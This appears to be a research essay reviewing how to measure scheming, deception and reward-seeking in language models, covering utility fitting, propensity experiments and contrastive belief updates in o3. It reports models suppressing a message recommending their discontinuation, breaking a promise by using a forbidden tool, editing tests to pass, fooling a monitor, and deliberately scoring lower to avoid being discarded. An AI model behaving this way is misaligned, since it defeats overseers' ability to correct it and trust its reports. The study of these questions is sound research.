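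Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming often relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, doesn't specify in advance what would count as scheming, and describes results in terms of what models "know" or "pretend". In one well-known story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the TaskRabbit website and deceived the worker about being a machine. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, models deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, but the researchers had told them to, so the result could show only that models follow instructions.

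They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model is told both to finish a task and to let itself be shut down. We could tell a model to recommend one dessert, inform it that another is better, and see how often it switches. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its inconsistency about shutdown isn't particular evidence that it has a goal of surviving.

Their comparison of a model to an actor is less convincing. They say that an actor who plays a gangster well tells us little about how that actor behaves off stage. This is true of one performance. But if a model takes up the same part in every setting where people use it, then knowing the part is very useful for predicting what it will do. The right response to the actor objection is therefore to test many settings, including some with nothing theatrical about them. (Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming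 is impossible or even unlikely in future.)

### Two unknowns

A second difficulty remains even with better controls. To test whether a lie detector for AI works, researchers need examples of models deceiving people and of models being honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we don't yet have suitable examples, because labeling one requires knowing both what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

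Suppose a company tells a model in its instructions that the company's heater has no known faults, but the model learned in training that the manufacturer recalled the heater. A customer asks whether the heater is safe, and the model says yes. The model may believe the heater was recalled and be trying to deceive the customer. It may believe the instructions and be answering honestly. Or it may be playing a salesman in what it takes to be fiction. The answer fits all three explanations, each of which pairs a different belief with a different goal.

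Smith and colleagues add that some deception is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A reflex is more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped being fooled. They apply the same reasoning to a model trained to assess loan applications. The training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised the model for mentioning nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. This fooled the monitor, but the model may not have planned to do so.

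Some researchers conclude that the beliefs and goals of current models are hard to establish, and that there may even be no single right answer about what they are. They recommend changing a model's circumstances in ways that should alter its beliefs, then measuring whether its actions change to match.

A related approach measures a model's beliefs separately from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model both how probable the relevant facts are and what it would do, then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for its decisions to make sense. For example, if a model recommends treatment whenever it puts the probability of a disease above 20%, then at that threshold a 20% chance of leaving a sick patient untreated must count as much as an 80% chance of treating a healthy one. The model therefore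 acts as if the first mistake were four times as bad. If the model says 20% but acts on a different estimate, this ratio will be wrong.

### Utilities fitted to choices

The largest claims about what models value come from simple choices between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. They used a list of 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers under the formula

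P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x's average is one unit higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The models' answers could have been inconsistent with any assignment of utilities. For example, a model might prefer a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot, a cycle that no ranking can reproduce. Answering at random for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the rate was below 1% for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that weren't used to fit them, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models.

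The answers therefore rank the outcomes, but this doesn't show that the models are trying to bring about the highest-ranked ones. A historian can rank battles by importance without wanting anyone to fight them. Models could also produce an orderly ranking by imitating their training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested that this was because the models learned from overlapping text.

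To connect the rankings with decisions, researchers asked models open questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also tested behaviour. For seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and never less than 88.9%. However, the behavioural experiments found a gap between the outcomes the models ranked highly and those that influenced their behaviour.

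The rankings also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* quotes a comment by Mazeika that such ratios came much closer to one when models could reason before answering. An agent that reasons at length before acting may therefore not have the preferences its one-letter answers suggest. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries also shifts with its deployment context, which is a reason to ascribe such preferences to a model in a particular setting and not to the network alone.

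Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers. This stops a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference, but it makes a model with that habit look indifferent. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together. For choices on standard economic tests, it uses a rule of this form:

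P(i) = (1 − ε) × exp(βU(i)) / Σ exp(βU(j)) + ε/n

Here U(i) is the utility of option i, β measures how strongly utility affects the choice, the sum covers all n options, and ε is the chance of a lapse, in which the model picks at random.

If a model chooses A over B 75% of the time, it may mildly prefer A, or it may strongly prefer A but choose at random half the time. We could distinguish these by making A much better. A model with a mild preference would then choose A nearly every time, while one that chooses at random half the time would stay at 75%. The paper also compares the preferences models show on a questionnaire with those that best explain their play in strategic games. This is a much harder check than predicting more answers to the same questionnaire.

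### Which circumstances change behaviour

Like Summerfield and colleagues, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) worked mostly at the UK AI Security Institute. They designed the study in *Propensity Inference* partly in response to those criticisms, registered their questions in advance, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 environments. In one environment, the model sorts workplace messages for a chief executive. One message recommends discontinuing the AI, and the researchers recorded whether the model suppressed it.

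They varied 12 features of the environments independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal, such as whether humans want something different from the AI or whether anyone will review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions not to misbehave. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature multiplied the odds of misbehaviour. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate to about 2%, and a 33% rate to 50%.

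Misbehaviour was so rare at first that Järviniemi and colleagues had to alter the environments to get any, and such alterations can easily produce a false result. Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario in which the model is under threat until it misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They can't conclude that the threat was the cause, because they selected wording that happened to work with it, and almost any change would probably have reduced the rate. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their alterations on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

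To compare the two groups of features, the researchers averaged how much the strategic ones improved the predictions when added first and when added last. For example, if strategic features alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50 and all 12 together by 100, the strategic ones contribute 60 when added first and 50 when added last, so their share is 55%. The actual shares were mostly between 30% and 70%, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Goal conflicts and explicit goals had the most consistent effects. When either had a large effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases.

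One strategic feature is whether the misbehaviour would work. If a model hides a message in order to avoid replacement, it should be less likely to hide it when doing so can't prevent the replacement. This feature had only small effects, which Järviniemi and colleagues treat as some evidence that models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They caution that the relevant clues were often subtle and that the models may not have drawn the intended conclusion. The small effects could therefore mean that the models didn't care about the outcome or that they didn't recognise whether the action would work.

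A strong effect of goal conflict on behavior can also have a harmless cause. Recent Claude models were especially sensitive to goal conflict in an environment where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, the models often failed to send the email, but the transcripts showed they had often stopped to ask for clarification. A model that was sabotaging the user could produce the same statistic. Järviniemi and colleagues say they had not managed to state explicit hypotheses about what the models believed or which outcomes they were acting towards.

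### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The experiments measure this in OpenAI's o3 by comparing pairs of copies trained to hold opposite beliefs about the grader.

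Their first design changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and it failed. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favours a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted that style. If we told a model only what its grader liked, it might likewise infer that users liked the same thing and be trying to please them. In the final design, the two authorities always want opposite things:

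gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, other wants f)

where f is some feature of the model's behaviour, such as the compact style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The most striking test concerned honesty rather than style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then do a coding task it could complete only with that tool. In the documents, either the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table's last column compares the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs.

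| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The supervisor, the promise and the task were the same in every cell.

This method tests a goal ascription without locating a goal variable. Researchers can't read the model's goal and don't know where it stores its beliefs about the grader, but they can push those beliefs in a known direction. If the model wants the grader's approval, its behaviour should change accordingly. This is like moving cheese to see whether a mouse turns, except that the researchers change the model's beliefs about the grader rather than the grader itself.

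The researchers also tested the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points in one, compared with 33 in its unmodified version, and 15 in the other, compared with 2.

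The trend during o3's training might appear only because later versions absorb the documents better. Højmark and colleagues found that leanings between other authorities stayed flat, but this doesn't fully rule out that explanation. If the early version already favoured the grader but remembered little of the documents, better memory would strengthen its leaning towards the grader while keeping its leaning between two authorities it didn't care about near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and found none adequate. Some doubt remains, since the rise was weaker on some tasks than on others and comes from a single training run.

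Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using the representation. But the representation may not be a goal variable. Like the maze network's cheese channels, it may carry information about what the model pursues without causing the model to pursue it. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that we should study an AI system's behaviour in its surroundings before looking inside for its attitudes, and in this case the behavioural evidence was clearer.

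### One ascription and its rivals

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it edits the test that detects the bug to make it pass. The agent might be seeking its grader's approval, or it might instead be following an instruction to make the tests pass, imitating programmers or fictional AIs that cheat, or repeating a trick that earned rewards in training.

| Rival explanation | What to change | If the rival is right | If the agent seeks approval |
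|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Forbid editing tests, but convince the agent that the grader checks only whether they pass | It stops editing tests | It still edits them |
| Imitation | Convince the agent that the grader rewards something no text shows anyone doing | It doesn't start doing it | It starts doing it |
| Habit | Convince the agent that this grader rejects edited tests | It edits them anyway | It looks for another way to score |

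Habit is the explanation that fits the present evidence worst. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks that Redwood's models had learned, and a habit of editing tests doesn't explain why those models became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences in matters as trivial as how to write a list.

Plain instruction following can't explain the results for o3, because the task instructions were the same whichever documents the model had learned from. It is harder to rule out that the model is trying to obey OpenAI and treats the grader's preferences as the most reliable guide to what OpenAI wants. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite, which counts against this explanation, but a model might trust a grader's scores over an executive's speeches. We could test this by convincing the model that the grader has a fault that OpenAI is about to correct.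 A model trying to obey OpenAI should then ignore the faulty score, whereas a model that wants the grader's approval should keep pursuing it until the fault is corrected.

The simplest kind of imitation would be copying behaviour described in the documents. Højmark and colleagues guarded against this by describing only what each authority preferred, never what AI models did, and by giving both authorities equal amounts of text. Role play is a more serious alternative explanation, since the model may have learned to play an AI that cares about its score. If the effect disappears when we give the model a different character, we should ascribe the goal to the character. If the effect survives many such changes, the role-play explanation no longer makes different predictions from the claim that the network seeks approval.

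Another useful test would be to convince a model, if we could, that nobody will ever score its work. A model that sought approval would no longer have a reason to follow the grader's taste, but one that had come to regard that taste as good programming would still follow it.

It matters a good deal how researchers convince a model that its grader and user want different things. When they stated this conflict in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Its choice made it look loyal to users, although by its own account it wanted the grader's approval. This is one reason to instil the belief through training documents, where the model is less likely to see the conflict as a test.

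Even a model that passed all these tests might not want approval for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task. For example, a model might want developers to keep and deploy it, and value high scores only because they usually lead to that. To distinguish these two motivations, we would have to make them conflict, perhaps by convincing the model that developers will discard whichever version scores highest on this task. A model that wants reward on the current task would still try for the top score, while one that wants to be kept and deployed would deliberately score lower.
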